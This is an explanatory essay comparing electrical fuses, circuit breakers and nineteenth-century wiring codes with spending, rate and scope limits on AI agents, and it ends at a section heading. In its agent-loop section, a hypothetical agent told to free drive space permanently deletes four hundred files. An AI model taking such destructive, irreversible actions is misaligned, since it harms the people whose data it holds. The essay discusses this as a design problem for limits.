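# Automatic trip limits for AI agents and the example of electrical fuses

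## What fuses do and what limits on AI agents are

A trip limit is a preset value at which a device or program automatically stops an activity. The most familiar example is the fuse in household wiring, a short piece of metal that melts and opens the circuit when too much current flows. Someone must then replace it. A circuit breaker does the same job with a switch that opens by itself on a fault and that a person can close again. Programmers also use the term "circuit breaker" for software that cuts off requests in a similar way. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) uses it for something different, a method that alters an AI model's internal representations.

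Developers now place trip limits on AI agents, which are AI models that work towards a goal by taking a series of actions with software tools. The limits cap how much money an agent may spend, how often it may act and what it can access. Electrical engineers had a large advantage in setting such limits because they could test how much current a wire would bear and choose a fuse to match. It is much less clear whether anyone can specify limits for agents in the same way.

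### Current, heat and the wire

Electric current is the flow of charge through a conductor, and its unit is the ampere. Voltage is the push behind the flow. Resistance, in ohms, is the degree to which the conductor impedes it, so that current equals voltage divided by resistance (I = V/R). A wire that carries current turns some of the electrical energy into heat, at a rate of

P = I²R

where P is the power in watts. The square matters a great deal. A wire with a resistance of 0.1 ohm gives off 10 watts at 10 amperes, 40 watts at 20 amperes and 1,000 watts at 100 amperes. The last figure comes from the textbook chapter OpenStax's *Electric Hazards and the Human Body*, as an example of severe overheating in a wire meant for a few amperes.

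A warm wire also loses heat to its surroundings, so it can carry current up to some limit indefinitely without becoming too hot. OSHA's *Definitions applicable to this subpart*, part of the US safety rules for construction sites, calls this limit the wire's ampacity and defines it for the wire's conditions of use. The same wire can safely carry less current in a hot attic than in a cool cellar.

An overload occurs when too much current flows in a circuit although nothing is broken. EC&M's *Stumped by the Code?* (2016), a column in a magazine for electricians, gives the example of two hair dryers, each drawing 12.5 amperes, on one 20-ampere circuit. Together they draw 25 amperes, a quarter more than the circuit's rating, and the wire gives off about 1.56 times as much heat as it would at 20. By OSHA's definition, an overload does damage only if it "persists for a sufficient length of time",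 so there is usually some time to act.

A short circuit is an unintended low-resistance path across the supply, for instance where worn insulation lets the two wires of a toaster cord touch. In OpenStax's example, 120 volts across 0.1 ohm produces a current of 1,200 amperes and 144 kilowatts of heat, as much power as 96 of those hair dryers would use. The heat may also ionise material around the short, which lowers the resistance and raises the current further.

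A fuse sits in line with the wire it protects, so the same current passes through both. A US rule for wiring on ships, reproduced by FindLaw, states that the purpose of overcurrent protection is to open the circuit at a current that would make the conductor or its insulation dangerously hot. This statement of purpose does not mention the appliance at the end of the wire or the person holding it.

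Even some overheating can occur without blowing a fuse, because heat depends on resistance as well as current. OpenStax describes an appliance cord with a resistance of 2 ohms instead of 0.1 because some of its strands have broken. At 10 amperes, the cord gives off 200 watts of heat instead of 10, much more than is safe, but a 15-ampere fuse would not blow. Any fuse that did blow at that current would also stop the appliance from running. This is a missed fault, meaning harm that occurs without the limit being reached.

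### Why a fuse does not prevent shock

Electric shock is a more serious fault that a fuse does not catch. NIOSH (2009), the US institute for occupational safety, warns in a manual for trainee electricians that 0.02 amperes through the chest can kill, while a typical household fuse or breaker does not open until the current passes 20 amperes, a thousand times as much. Published thresholds for injury differ somewhat, but all are far below the current that would melt a fuse.

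According to OpenStax, a person with dry skin has a resistance of about 200,000 ohms, so 120 volts drives 0.6 milliamperes (thousandths of an ampere) through the body, which is too little to feel. The same person soaking wet may have a resistance of 10,000 ohms. The current then rises to 12 milliamperes, enough to clench the hand around the wire so that the victim cannot let go. That much extra current is negligible in a circuit built for 15 or 20 amperes.

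NIOSH recounts the death of an 18-year-old restaurant worker who touched a live prong while plugging a toaster into a floor outlet, about ten minutes after someone had mopped the floor. Current passed through his chest for three to eight minutes, until the manager found the right breaker and switched it off by hand. The wiring had never been in danger, and two electricians who later examined the circuit found no serious problems.

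There is a partial exception when the metal case of an appliance has a ground wire. A live wire that touches the case then produces a very large current, which opens the fuse or breaker. Nave explains in *Fuses and Breakers* that the fuse or breaker often will not open without the ground wire. Nave also reports a test in which a live 120-volt wire touched a copper water pipe and the 20-ampere breaker did not open.

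Unlike a fuse, a ground-fault circuit interrupter protects people from shock. It compares the current going out with the current coming back and trips when they differ by as little as 0.006 amperes, according to CPSC's *What Is a GFCI?*, a fact sheet from the US consumer safety agency. UCF's *Electrical Safety*, a university edition of a physics textbook, traces the usual setting to the largest shock that physicists accept as harmless, 5 milliamperes. Protecting people from shock therefore took a device that measures something else, not a smaller fuse, with a threshold based on the human body instead of the wire.

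### The agent loop

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that on its own can only take in text and produce text. In September 2025, the software developer Simon Willison settled on a definition of an agent as a model that uses tools "in a bounded loop" to achieve a goal. The goal may come from a person or from another model, since some agents start sub-agents and give them tasks.

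In each pass of the loop, an ordinary program sends the model a request containing the goal, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with a tool call, a request to use a program outside the model for an action such as a search, a payment or a deletion. The ordinary program carries out the call, adds the result to the record and sends the model a new request. According to januverma's *LLM-based Agents*, the loop ends when the task is complete or when it meets a stopping condition.

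A few months earlier, Willison had noted a blunter definition: "An AI agent is an LLM wrecking its environment in a loop." Suppose a company tells an agent to free up space on a shared drive. On its first pass the agent lists the files, and on the second it checks when anyone last opened them. On the third it deletes four hundred. This is its first change to the drive, and it is permanent if there is no backup.

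Each pass also costs money. Companies that sell access to models count text in tokens, units of about a short word or part of a word, and bill for the tokens that go in as well as those that come out. The record grows as the work goes on, because, as dfang, in *What is an AI Agent?*, points out, every tool call and every result goes back into it. If the first request contains s tokens and each pass adds a more, then n passes send a total of

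ns + an(n − 1)/2

tokens to the model. With s at 2,000 and a at 1,000, ten passes send 65,000 tokens and a hundred passes send 5.15 million. Ten times the work costs about 79 times as much input, which is one way in which a budget overrun begins. Real bills usually grow less steeply than this. Many providers charge less for text that they have recently processed, and developers shorten the record, partly because a long one makes the agent work less well. But a count of passes is a poor guide to cost unless one also knows how long the record has become.

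According to a book chapter from Manning, an agent differs from an ordinary automated procedure because the model itself determines the next step and when to stop. A trip limit takes control of when to stop away from the model. This fits OSHA's definition of "automatic" well: "operating by its own mechanism when actuated by some impersonal influence". An instruction in the agent's text to spend no more than ten dollars is not a trip limit in this sense, because it works only if the model follows it.

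The natural place for a trip limit is the ordinary program that carries out an agent's tool calls, because every call passes through it, much as all the current in a circuit passes through the fuse. But counting calls works only if the count fairly reflects what the calls set in motion. If one of the tools runs code, a single call can start a script that sends ten thousand messages, and a counter in the program will record only one action.

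### Limits on money, rate and scope

A spending cap is a trip limit on money. It can apply to the cost of running the agent, which is mostly tokens and fees for paid tools, or to what the agent spends on purchases, if it has a tool for buying things. A cap on running costs does not limit purchases, since an agent can use $0.40 worth of tokens to order a $4,000 flight.

A rate limit is a trip limit on the number of actions in a period, such as thirty emails an hour. Damage builds up more slowly, which gives people time to notice. A rate limit does not cap the total damage, since an agent that stays just under it may continue for weeks.

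A scope limit restricts which systems and data an agent can reach and what kinds of action it can take. It might let the agent read a folder but not change it, or pay only suppliers on a list. The limit doesn't depend on a running total, so a forbidden action fails at the first attempt. In a house, it is more like the choice of which rooms have sockets than the size of the fuse.

The three limits would affect the agent on the shared drive differently. A five-dollar cap on tokens would end a loop in which the agent rereads the same files all night, but it would probably not prevent the deletion, which takes about as many tokens as reading a list. In that respect the deletion is more like an electric shock than an overload, because a small amount in the wrong place does the damage. A rate limit of twenty deletions an hour would save most of the files if somebody checked within a few hours.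 Taking away the deletion tool would save all of them, but then the agent could not do its job.

### Five questions for any trip limit

Fuses, trading halts and caps on agents have little in common physically, but the same questions apply to each of them:

1. What quantity does it measure?
2. Where does its threshold come from?
3. How quickly does it act?
4. What passes before it has acted?
5. Who resets it?

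A household fuse measures current by how much it heats a strip of metal. It does not measure the temperature of the wire in the wall or where the current goes. Current is a good substitute for the wire's temperature as long as the wire is undamaged and as thick as expected, but not when a cord is worn.

A fuse's threshold is chosen to suit the wire it protects. US wiring rules generally allow no more than 15 amperes of protection for 14-gauge copper, a common household size, according to EC&M's *NEC requirements for overcurrent protection*. Fuses come in standard sizes, and if none matches the wire's capacity, the rule for ships permits the next size up, to a maximum of 150 percent of that capacity. The fuse's own rating is based on tests, and UL's *Low-Voltage Fuses* (2022) sets the test conditions for each class. "Rating" here means the current that a fuse or wire can carry continuously,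 though some household guides use the word for the higher current that blows the fuse.

A fuse opens faster the further the current exceeds its rating, and manufacturers publish this relationship as a time-current curve. At twice its rated current, a standard fuse may take about a second to open, a fast fuse a tenth of a second, and a slow fuse tens of seconds. Slow fuses exist because some working appliances, such as the microwave oven mentioned in Energy Education's *Fuse*, briefly draw extra current when they start. A fast fuse in such an appliance would cause false trips, cutting the power when nothing was wrong.

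A fuse always lets some energy through before it opens the circuit, mainly as heat. Engineers call this the let-through. The 144-kilowatt short circuit releases 1,440 joules every hundredth of a second, enough to warm ten grams of copper by about 370 degrees Celsius. A fuse is adequate if the wire and its insulation can absorb the let-through.

When a fuse blows, a person has to replace it to restore the circuit. An Edison fuse from about 1883, held by The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, worked this way. NIOSH tells electricians to find the cause before replacing a fuse, and Energy Education advises householders to unplug or switch off whatever was running, since otherwise the new fuse will blow at once. Both warn against fitting a larger fuse. A 30-ampere fuse in a 20-ampere circuit, which is NIOSH's example, restores power but can let the wire give off 2.25 times the heat it was chosen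 for.

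## Fuses and the first wiring codes, 1880 to 1897

Electric lighting reached American mills and shops before anyone had written rules for wiring it, and fires followed. *Electricity for the Entertainment Electrician & Technician*, a textbook for stage electricians, reports at least 23 fires in New England by the end of 1881. Histories of the wiring code usually link this figure to 65 mills with electric lights, which would be about one fire for every three installations, though their wording varies.

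The New York Post's *Fire from Electric Wires*, published on 5 May 1881, reported an accident that had alarmed insurers. The next day Thomas Edison wrote to the New York Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurers, that his company's lighting system was "absolutely free from any possible danger from fire", even next to the most flammable material. His company blamed its competitors' arc lamps, which burned an open spark between two carbon rods and had caused many fires. In a January 1882 bulletin, the Edison Electric Light Co complained that these had "somewhat prejudiced insurance people". A spark from an arc lamp can set fire to a shop window while the current in the wires is normal, so the total of 23 fires does not show how many a fuse would have prevented.

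### Rules without an automatic stop

The New York insurers adopted their first standard on 19 October 1881. Lynett's *NEC* (1999), a short history that an insurance official wrote in 1950, reprints it in full. Wires had to have two coats of insulation and 50 percent more conductivity than the planned lamps needed. Arc lamps had to have glass globes to catch the sparks. If the supply came from outside, the building needed a shut-off at the point of entry, and the owner had to turn the current off when the lights were not in use.

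Nothing in these rules would stop a fault automatically. The extra conductivity cuts a wire's resistance by a third, so the wire gives off a third less heat at the planned load. This provides a safety margin but does not limit the current. An owner could use up the margin by adding lamps, and a short circuit would exceed it at once and continue until somebody reached the shut-off.

The insurers required anyone applying to use electric light to state the number and kind of lamps and send in at least three feet of the wire, with an electrician's certificate of how much current it could carry. There was no public table to check the certificate against, so the insurers relied heavily on the electrician.

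### Edison's safety wire

A device that could stop a fault automatically already existed. Edison (1880), in *Safety-conductor for electric lights*, a patent granted on 4 May 1880, describes a "very small conductor" placed in the main wires of a house or, preferably, in the circuit of each lamp. An abnormal current melts it, as in a modern fuse. (Popular accounts often date Edison's fuse patent to 1890, perhaps by confusion with a later patent for a fuse block.)

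The patent's two claims cover a shell around the safety wire, not the wire itself, which Edison had already shown in other applications. The shell takes the mechanical strain off the thin wire and keeps drops of molten metal from falling on carpets and furniture. Drops from an uncovered fuse could start a fire, and most later rules for fuses included some precaution against this.

Edison's purpose for the device differed from the one regulators would later adopt. He wanted to guard against currents large enough to damage the lamps or waste energy, and he did not mention the wires in the walls. He also gave no figure in amperes. The safety wire was to carry the current designed for its branch "but no more", so the installer had to find a wire that would do this.

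Telegraph engineers had used the same principle against lightning. *On the heating effects of electric currents* (1884), by William Preece, an engineer at the British Post Office, lists the melting of thin wires among several older methods of protecting telegraph lines. Other methods included letting the lightning jump across a small air gap or discharge through a vacuum. Submarine cables had fine platinum wires designed to melt. A melting wire did not always break cleanly. Later in the 1880s another British engineer, A. C. Cockburn, hung a small weight from the middle of a fuse wire so that the wire would pull apart as it softened.

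### The British rules of 1882

In Britain, too, an insurance company acted first. According to the IET's *A brief history of the IEE Wiring Regulations*, the Phoenix Fire Office published wiring rules by Musgrave Heaphy in February 1882. That May the Society of Telegraph Engineers and of Electricians appointed a committee on fire risks, which finished its work in about six weeks. Its members included Preece and the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin.

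The committee's *Rules and Regulations for the prevention of Fire Risks*, dated 21 June 1882, recommended a safety fuse on the main circuit and another wherever a larger wire led into a smaller one. A note described fuses as "of the very essence of safety" and added that they should always have incombustible cases.

Under the rules, fuses are meant to keep every part of a conductor from ever exceeding 150 degrees Fahrenheit (about 66 degrees Celsius). This limit is for faults, since according to the same note, a wire that becomes even perceptibly warm under its ordinary current is too small. The committee evidently did not expect fuses to protect people, because it dealt with electric shock separately, by limiting the voltage inside buildings.

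A temperature limit was a better rule than Edison's "but no more", because heat does the damage. But an installer could not use it directly, since a fuse responds to current and the committee had not stated how much current would heat a given wire to 150 degrees.

### How much current a wire can take

The answer comes from setting the heat that a wire produces equal to the heat that it loses. Suppose a long bare wire has diameter d and carries a current C, the usual symbol at the time. If ρ is the resistivity of the metal, the resistance of a unit length is ρ divided by the cross-sectional area, or 4ρ/(πd²). The heat produced in that length each second is therefore

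4ρC²/(πd²)

The wire loses heat through its surface, which has an area of πd per unit length. If each unit of surface loses h units of heat per second for every degree by which the wire is hotter than the air, and the wire is t degrees hotter, the loss is

πdht

A wire at a steady temperature loses heat as fast as it produces it. Setting the two expressions equal gives C² = (π²ht/4ρ)d³, and hence

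C = a d^(3/2), where a = (π/2)√(ht/ρ)

Doubling the diameter thus lets a wire carry about 2.8 times the current at the same temperature. The constant a depends on the metal, how well the surface sheds heat, and how hot the wire may become. Current varies with diameter in the same way whether one is calculating the current that melts a wire, with t taken up to the melting point, or the current it can carry safely, with a much smaller t.

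Electricians know this as Preece's law, though Preece was probably not the first to state it. George Forbes, a British professor, claimed to have published it in 1882. He set out his derivation in *On the relation which ought to subsist between the strength of an electric current ...* (1884), which he read to the Society of Telegraph Engineers on 27 March, the same day the Royal Society heard Preece's paper.

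Forbes objected to a rule that he believed fire insurers had adopted, which limited current to 1,000 amperes per square inch of copper. Under that rule, doubling a wire's diameter quadruples the permitted current, because the area quadruples, but the surface that sheds heat only doubles. The rule is therefore very strict for thin wires and too generous for thick ones. Forbes thought it had done little harm so far because most installations were small.

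He himself wanted to light 100,000 lamps, which he estimated would need 70,000 amperes. The insurers' rule would allow a solid copper conductor about 24 centimetres thick to carry that current. Forbes calculated that the conductor would have to be 34.4 centimetres thick, even if it could run 81 degrees Celsius hotter than the air.

### What the tests showed

Forbes checked the formula by coating wires of different thicknesses with beeswax and increasing the current until the wax melted, at 58 degrees Celsius in a room at 18. If the formula were exact, the current divided by d^(3/2) would have been the same for every wire, but it fell by about a third between a wire 0.58 millimetres thick and one 1.58 millimetres thick. The current divided by the diameter varied much less.

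Forbes attributed this to moving air, which he thought carried heat away from thin wires at about the same rate regardless of their thickness. On this view, a thin wire can carry more current than the formula predicts. This makes wiring in a wall safer but is a defect in a fuse, because the fuse will not melt when it should.

A fuse's length also affected the current at which it melted. Forbes had records of tests on lead wires, though he had not done the tests himself and would not vouch for their close accuracy. A lead wire 1.28 millimetres thick melted at 9.5 amperes when it was 30 centimetres long, but at 16.87 amperes when it was 2.5 centimetres long. The metal clamps at the ends drew off heat, and no part of a short wire was far from a clamp. The calculated figure for the long wire was only 5.8 amperes. Someone who chose a short lead fuse by calculation alone might have expected it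 to melt at about a third of the current actually needed.

Preece tested many metals over the next few years. *On the heating effects of electric currents. No II* (1887) described the law as proved, but Forbes, who had seen the early results, thought they supported his own finding about thin wires. Both could be right if the law holds only above a certain thickness. *On the heating effects of electric currents. No. III* (1888) gave what Preece called final values of the constant, for wires "of such thicknesses" that they followed the law strictly.

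For copper, with the diameter in inches and the current in amperes, Preece's constant is 10,244, as quoted by PCD&F, a trade magazine for designers of circuit boards. No. 14 copper wire, the household size mentioned earlier, is 0.0641 inches thick. The current that melts it is therefore

C = 10,244 × 0.0641^(3/2) ≈ 166 amperes

This figure has no time attached to it. According to PCD&F, Preece raised the current until his sample glowed bright red and took the reading just before it melted, without considering how long that took. A later equation, which engineers credit to an otherwise obscure I. M. Onderdonk, does give a time. It assumes that the wire loses no heat at all, which is nearly true for the first few seconds. For copper that starts at 20 degrees Celsius, the time to reach the melting point is

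time in seconds = 0.0346 × (A/C)²

where A is the cross-section in square mils, or millionths of a square inch. No. 14 wire has a cross-section of about 3,230 square mils. In a short circuit of 1,200 amperes, like the one in the toaster cord, it would reach its melting point in about a quarter of a second, so a fuse has to open faster than that to save the wire. A mild overload leaves far more time. Forbes mentions cables whose insulation was unaffected by a few hours of heavy current but hot and soft after 24 to 30 hours.

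### From the melting point to a rating

By 1897 American electricians had an official figure for how much current a wire could carry. That year's *National Electrical Code*, from the National Board of Fire Underwriters, allowed 12 amperes in No. 14 wire with rubber insulation, about a fourteenth of the 166 amperes that melts the copper. At 166 amperes the wire would give off at least 190 times as much heat as at 12.

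The gap is so large because heat damages the insulation before it damages the copper. According to a note under the table, the limit for rubber-covered wire is meant to prevent "gradual deterioration" of the insulation by heat, not to keep it from catching fire. The same wire with weatherproof insulation, which is impregnated against moisture, may carry 16 amperes.

The lower figure for rubber reflects how much warmth it can stand for years on end. Forbes's calculations suggest that trapped heat was not the reason. He found, to his surprise, that a thin wire in open air usually runs cooler with insulation than without, because the covering gives it a larger surface from which to lose heat.

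The threshold thus rests on a judgement about acceptable wear, which is then converted into amperes using physics. By Forbes's formula, a bare polished No. 14 wire in a room at 20 degrees Celsius would reach the British limit of 150 degrees Fahrenheit at about 13 amperes. This is close to the American figure of 12 amperes, partly by luck, since the formula is for bare wire and overstates the heating of thin wires. But it does show that the American figure is reasonable, and that figure is not far below today's 15.

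The code gives no derivation for its table. The figures nevertheless follow the d^(3/2) law much more closely than the insurers' old rule of thumb:

| Copper conductor | Diameter, inches | Amperes at 1,000 per square inch | Amperes by d^(3/2), taking No. 14 as 12 | Amperes in the 1897 code, rubber-covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 14 | 0.064 | 3.2 | 12 | 12 |
| No. 6 | 0.162 | 21 | 48 | 46 |
| No. 0000 | 0.460 | 166 | 231 | 210 |
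| Largest cable listed | 1.41 (if solid) | 1,571 | 1,243 | 1,050 |

The old rule would have allowed No. 14 wire about a quarter of the current the code permits, and the largest cable one and a half times its limit in the code.

The step from 166 to 12 is the important one for anyone setting limits on an AI agent. Preece's constant describes when a piece of metal fails. To set a useful limit, somebody had to decide what to protect, find out how much heat it could bear, and express that as a quantity a fuse responds to. A program that reliably stops an agent at ten dollars, like a fuse that reliably melts at ten amperes, can still have the wrong limit.

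### The 1897 code as a specification

The rules on fuses cover the capacity of the wire, the rating of the fuse and the testing of the fuse, each depending on the one before. Rule 16 lists the carrying capacities of wires. Under Rule 21e, the rated capacity of a fuse may not exceed the allowable capacity of the wire. A fuse on No. 14 rubber-covered wire must therefore be marked 12 amperes or less, whatever the customer wants to run from the wire.

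Rule 45 requires the maker to stamp a fuse with about 80 percent of the greatest current it can carry indefinitely. A fuse stamped 12 can therefore carry 15 amperes, an overload of about 25 percent, without melting. This margin prevents many false trips, but a steady 14 amperes will never melt the fuse even though it exceeds the wire's capacity. The rubber insulation may then age faster than the table was meant to allow.

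The code also explains how to find the greatest current. For ordinary open fuses of up to 500 amperes, a tester may treat the current that melts the fuse in about five minutes as its melting point, because by then the fuse is almost as hot as it will get. Enclosed fuses take much longer because the material around them has to warm up too. The stamp therefore reflects how the finished fuse behaves, including the effects of its length, terminals and casing. A calculation from the metal's thickness would not have been good enough, given what the lead wires had shown.

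Circuit breakers, then used mainly in power stations and with motors, had a different rule. An installer could set one up to about 30 percent above the capacity of the wire, or higher if the circuit also had a fuse. In practice, this limit was nearly the same as the one for fuses. On a 12-ampere wire, a breaker could be set to open at 15.6 amperes, and a fuse stamped 12 would melt at a little over 15. The breaker rule looks more lenient mostly because a breaker's setting was the current at which it opened, while the number stamped on a fuse was lower than the current that melted it.

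Rule 44 requires a cut-out, meaning the fuse together with its holder, to open a short circuit successfully with a fuse rated 50 percent above the cut-out's design current and at 25 percent above its design voltage. A holder for 20 amperes at 110 volts would have to pass with a 30-ampere fuse at 137.5 volts. The cut-out must also have a cover, unless it sits in an approved cabinet, so that molten metal cannot start a fire, the same danger that had worried Edison about carpets seventeen years earlier.

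The test's weakness is that the code does not state how large the short-circuit current should be. It refers only to "the most severe conditions" that the device is likely to meet in practice. It also sets no maximum time for opening. The five minutes in Rule 45 apply to a small overload and are far too long for a short circuit, which may damage the wire in a quarter of a second.

### Where the fuses go

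The code also regulates where fuses go, because a correctly rated fuse is useless in the wrong place. It requires a cut-out as near as possible to the point where the supply enters the building, and this cut-out must be able to cut off all the current. Rule 21b requires another wherever the wire size changes, unless the fuse in the larger wire is small enough to protect the smaller one too.

Suppose a house has a main of No. 6 wire with a 46-ampere fuse, and a branch of No. 14 wire rated for 12 amperes. With only the main fuse, a fault that drew 40 amperes through the branch would not melt the fuse, and the branch wire would give off about eleven times as much heat as at its rated current. A 12-ampere fuse at the start of the branch would melt, and the rest of the house would keep its lights. Setting nested limits so that the one nearest the fault trips first is called coordination. In 1897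 it depended only on the fuses' ampere ratings. The code did not require the larger fuse to be slower, so a severe short circuit in the branch might melt both.

Rule 21d allows incandescent lamps on a single fuse to draw no more than six amperes in total, except with written permission for large chandeliers. The code does not give the reason, but one benefit is that fewer lamps go out when a fuse blows. At the 0.7 amperes per lamp that Forbes had assumed in 1884, the limit would be eight lamps.

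Motors overload from time to time in normal use, and a fuse that blew each time would tempt the owner to install a larger one. The code therefore recommends making the leads to a motor thick enough to carry at least 50 percent more than its rated current, which allows for "inevitable overloading" without a fuse too large for the wire. It recommends a similar margin for arc lamps, which draw a heavy current on starting.

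The 1881 standard had also required 50 percent extra capacity, but then the extra capacity was the only protection against overload. In 1897 it allowed a larger fuse to be used that would still protect the wire. The same choice arises with any trip limit that keeps interrupting legitimate work. One can raise the limit and accept more risk, or first strengthen what the limit protects so that it can be raised safely.

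The code covers the replacement of a blown fuse in less detail. Cut-outs must be readily accessible and either in plain sight or in an approved box, so fuses are easy to replace. The code does not require anyone to look for the cause first, but anyone can spot a wrong replacement by comparing the stamp on the new fuse with the table.

### Insurers and the testing of equipment

The rules mattered because fire insurers could cancel the policies of those who ignored them, without needing a law or a court. In August 1883, after a fire at Edison's premises on Pearl and Goerck Streets, the New York Board of Fire Underwriters told him it was recommending that all insurance companies cancel their policies on the property. The board was complaining about a lack of precautions, including the handling of waste, rather than about the wiring, but it could make the same threat over any fire hazard.

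Insurers were much less willing to recommend anything. In *Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to William A Anderson*, written in May 1883, Edison asked for a statement he hoped to use in his catalogue, saying that the underwriters knew of no fire caused by his system. Two days later he accepted that a rule made this impossible. He thought the rule should be abolished, as it was natural to want "a little encouragement" for what his company had done to prevent fires.

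By 1897, the National Board of Fire Underwriters had printed a list of about thirty brands of rubber-covered wire that met its standard, along with their manufacturers. The insulation had to be at least 3/64 of an inch thick and still have a resistance of one megohm (a million ohms) per mile after two weeks in water, three days in limewater and three minutes at 550 volts. Inspection offices kept recent test results for anyone who wanted to see them. Makers of new insulating materials had to submit them for testing before selling them.

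A list like this needs somebody to do the testing. Underwriters' Laboratories, now known as UL, began in about 1893 with one engineer, a table, two chairs and a few dollars' worth of electrical equipment. William Merrill, the Laboratories' president, gave this account in his introduction to Brearley's history, *A Symbol of Safety* (1923). The Laboratories hold the book's copyright, so the account is naturally a flattering one. Merrill also recalled an early rule that the engineer should express no opinion until field engineers from separate territories had reviewed it. If they followed this rule, a mistaken test in one office was less likely to become a national standard.

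Testing made the rules much easier to enforce. An inspector in 1897 only had to identify the wire, read the stamp on the fuse and check that the fuse's rating was no higher than the wire's. He did not have to understand why current varies with d^(3/2), or heat a fuse for five minutes. Pierce and Richardson published a handbook in 1896 that explained the underwriters' code to insurance inspectors, many of whom were not electricians. This kind of check assumes that one piece of No. 14 copper behaves much like another. It would be harder to apply to an agent, whose possible damage depends on the task and on the systems it can reach.

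### From many codes to one

Insurers wrote the 1897 code with others, and Lynett traces how it grew out of separate sets of rules. The National Board of Fire Underwriters took over the New York rules in 1882, and Boston's insurers issued similar ones a month later. The electric light companies' association published its own code in 1891. In 1893 C. M. Goddard, of the New England Insurance Exchange, brought together inspectors from insurance boards in the United States and Canada, who produced a national code that March. Only insurers wrote this code, and the electric light companies kept their own rules.

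A joint conference began work on the code in 1895. Its delegates came from nine associations, including those of insurers, architects, mechanical and electrical engineers, street railways and electric light companies. They voted unanimously to recommend the finished code to their members. The companies that had to follow the code had therefore helped to write it, which probably made its rules, including the six-ampere rule, easier to accept. Their involvement may also have made some rules milder, but the published text contains no record of the bargaining.

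The code allowed the "Inspection Department having jurisdiction" to grant written exceptions on several points, such as the insulation of heavy machines. The code itself had no legal force, as Lynett points out. It became binding when an insurer made it a condition of cover or a city adopted it as law.

Britain had fuses and a temperature limit in its rules fifteen years earlier, a technically stronger start, but took longer to agree on a standard. Insurers did not recognise the engineers' authority and kept to their own rules. According to the IET, at least 26 sets of rules existed by 1899, and a contractor wiring a house had to satisfy both the electricity supplier and the householder's insurer. The engineers tried to win the insurers over before publishing their 1897 edition, with little success. By 1916 more than 50 insurers had adopted the engineers' regulations as standard.

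## Circuit breakers and the faults that fuses miss, 1900 to 2002

The fuses of 1897 suited lamps, which draw a fairly steady current, but a motor draws several times its running current until it picks up speed. A turning motor generates a voltage that opposes the supply and limits the current, and this voltage is absent at standstill. A half-horsepower motor on a 120-volt circuit might draw 10 amperes when running and 60 for the first second or so.

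A single current threshold cannot both protect the wire and let the motor start. A switch that opens instantly at 15 amperes protects No. 14 wire but cuts the power every time the motor starts. Raising the setting to 65 amperes lets the motor start, but the wire can then carry 60 amperes all day, giving off 16 times as much heat as at 15. The same wire can easily carry 60 amperes for one second because it takes time to warm up, so the device has to respond to how long a current lasts as well as how large it is.

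A fuse does this to some extent, since its metal also takes time to heat. The usual household breaker does it with two elements that work the same latch. The slow element is a strip of two bonded metals that expand by different amounts when warm. The circuit's current flows through the strip and heats it, and the strip bends until it releases the latch, which lets a spring pull the contacts apart. The fast element is an electromagnet that pulls the latch directly when the current reaches a threshold, typically about ten times the breaker's rating. Because nothing has to heat up first, the breaker can then open in about a hundredth of a second. The firm of Hugo Stotz, a German engineer, applied for a patent on a small breaker of this thermal-magnetic type in 1924, and such breakers later replaced fuses in most new houses.

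### A time-current curve in numbers

The slow part of a breaker's time-current curve follows from how the strip heats and cools. The strip gains heat in proportion to the square of the current I and loses it in proportion to how much warmer it is than its surroundings. If it starts cold, its temperature after t seconds has risen by an amount proportional to

I²(1 − e^(−t/τ))

where τ is a time that depends on the size and cooling of the strip. Let I₀ be the smallest current that will ever trip the breaker. The strip releases the latch when the expression reaches I₀², which gives

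t = τ ln[I²/(I² − I₀²)]

The table applies this to a 15-ampere breaker, using plausible, illustrative values of 17.25 amperes for I₀ and 100 seconds for τ. The limits in the last column come from the UL standard for breakers, as InspectAPedia's *FPE Stab Lok Circuit Breaker Test* describes it.

| Current, amperes | Multiple of rating | Time to open | UL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | Stays closed | Must stay closed |
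| 20.25 | 1.35 | 2 minutes 9 seconds | 1 hour |
| 30 | 2 | 40 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 60 | 4 | 8.6 seconds | |
| 150 | 10 | About 0.01 seconds (magnetic) | |

A motor that draws 60 amperes for one second as it starts does not trip the breaker. If its shaft jams and it keeps drawing 60 amperes, the breaker opens after 8.6 seconds. A breaker that has been running near its rating opens sooner than the table shows, because the strip is already warm. This is an advantage because the wire is already warm too.

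The standard gives manufacturers a wide tolerance. A breaker carrying 1.35 times its rated current may take up to an hour to trip, while the wire gives off 1.8 times its rated heat. This is tolerable because the wire is rated for years of continuous use, and an occasional hour of extra warmth ages the insulation only slightly. A much stricter limit would cause false trips in breakers that were a little too sensitive.

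### Let-through and interrupting capacity

A breaker is fast enough if it opens the circuit before the wire receives more heat than it can withstand. A current I flowing for t seconds through a wire of resistance R produces I²t × R joules of heat. Engineers leave out R and give the breaker's let-through as I²t, in ampere-squared seconds, which they can compare directly with the I²t that the wire can withstand.

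It takes about 47,000 ampere-squared seconds to heat No. 14 copper wire with ordinary plastic insulation from 75 degrees Celsius, a common limit for continuous use, to 150, a common limit for a brief fault. Melting the copper from room temperature takes about 360,000 ampere-squared seconds by Onderdonk's equation. A breaker that opens a 1,200-ampere short circuit in a hundredth of a second lets through 14,400, so the insulation survives. At that current, the wire would reach its 150-degree limit in about a thirtieth of a second.

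The magnetic element also reduces damage at the fault. At 150 amperes, the thermal strip in the example would take 1.3 seconds to trip the breaker alone and would let through about 30,000 ampere-squared seconds. With the magnet, the breaker would let through about 225. The wire could withstand either amount, but a short circuit that throws sparks for more than a second is much more likely to set fire to something nearby.

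When a breaker's contacts open, the current at first continues across the gap as an arc. The breaker draws the arc into a stack of metal plates that split and cool it. Alternating current at 60 hertz falls to zero 120 times a second, which gives the arc a chance to go out. If the current is too large, the arc may keep burning or burst the case. The largest current that a device can stop safely is its interrupting capacity. For household breakers this is commonly 10,000 amperes, even when the breaker is rated for only 15.

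An engineer compares a breaker's interrupting capacity with the largest current the supply could deliver. A 25-kilovolt-ampere transformer supplies 104 amperes at 240 volts under full load. If its impedance is 2 percent, a short circuit across its terminals draws 104/0.02, or about 5,200 amperes, so a breaker that can interrupt 10,000 amperes is adequate. The 1897 code gave no interrupting capacity for its cut-outs.

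### Which breaker opens first

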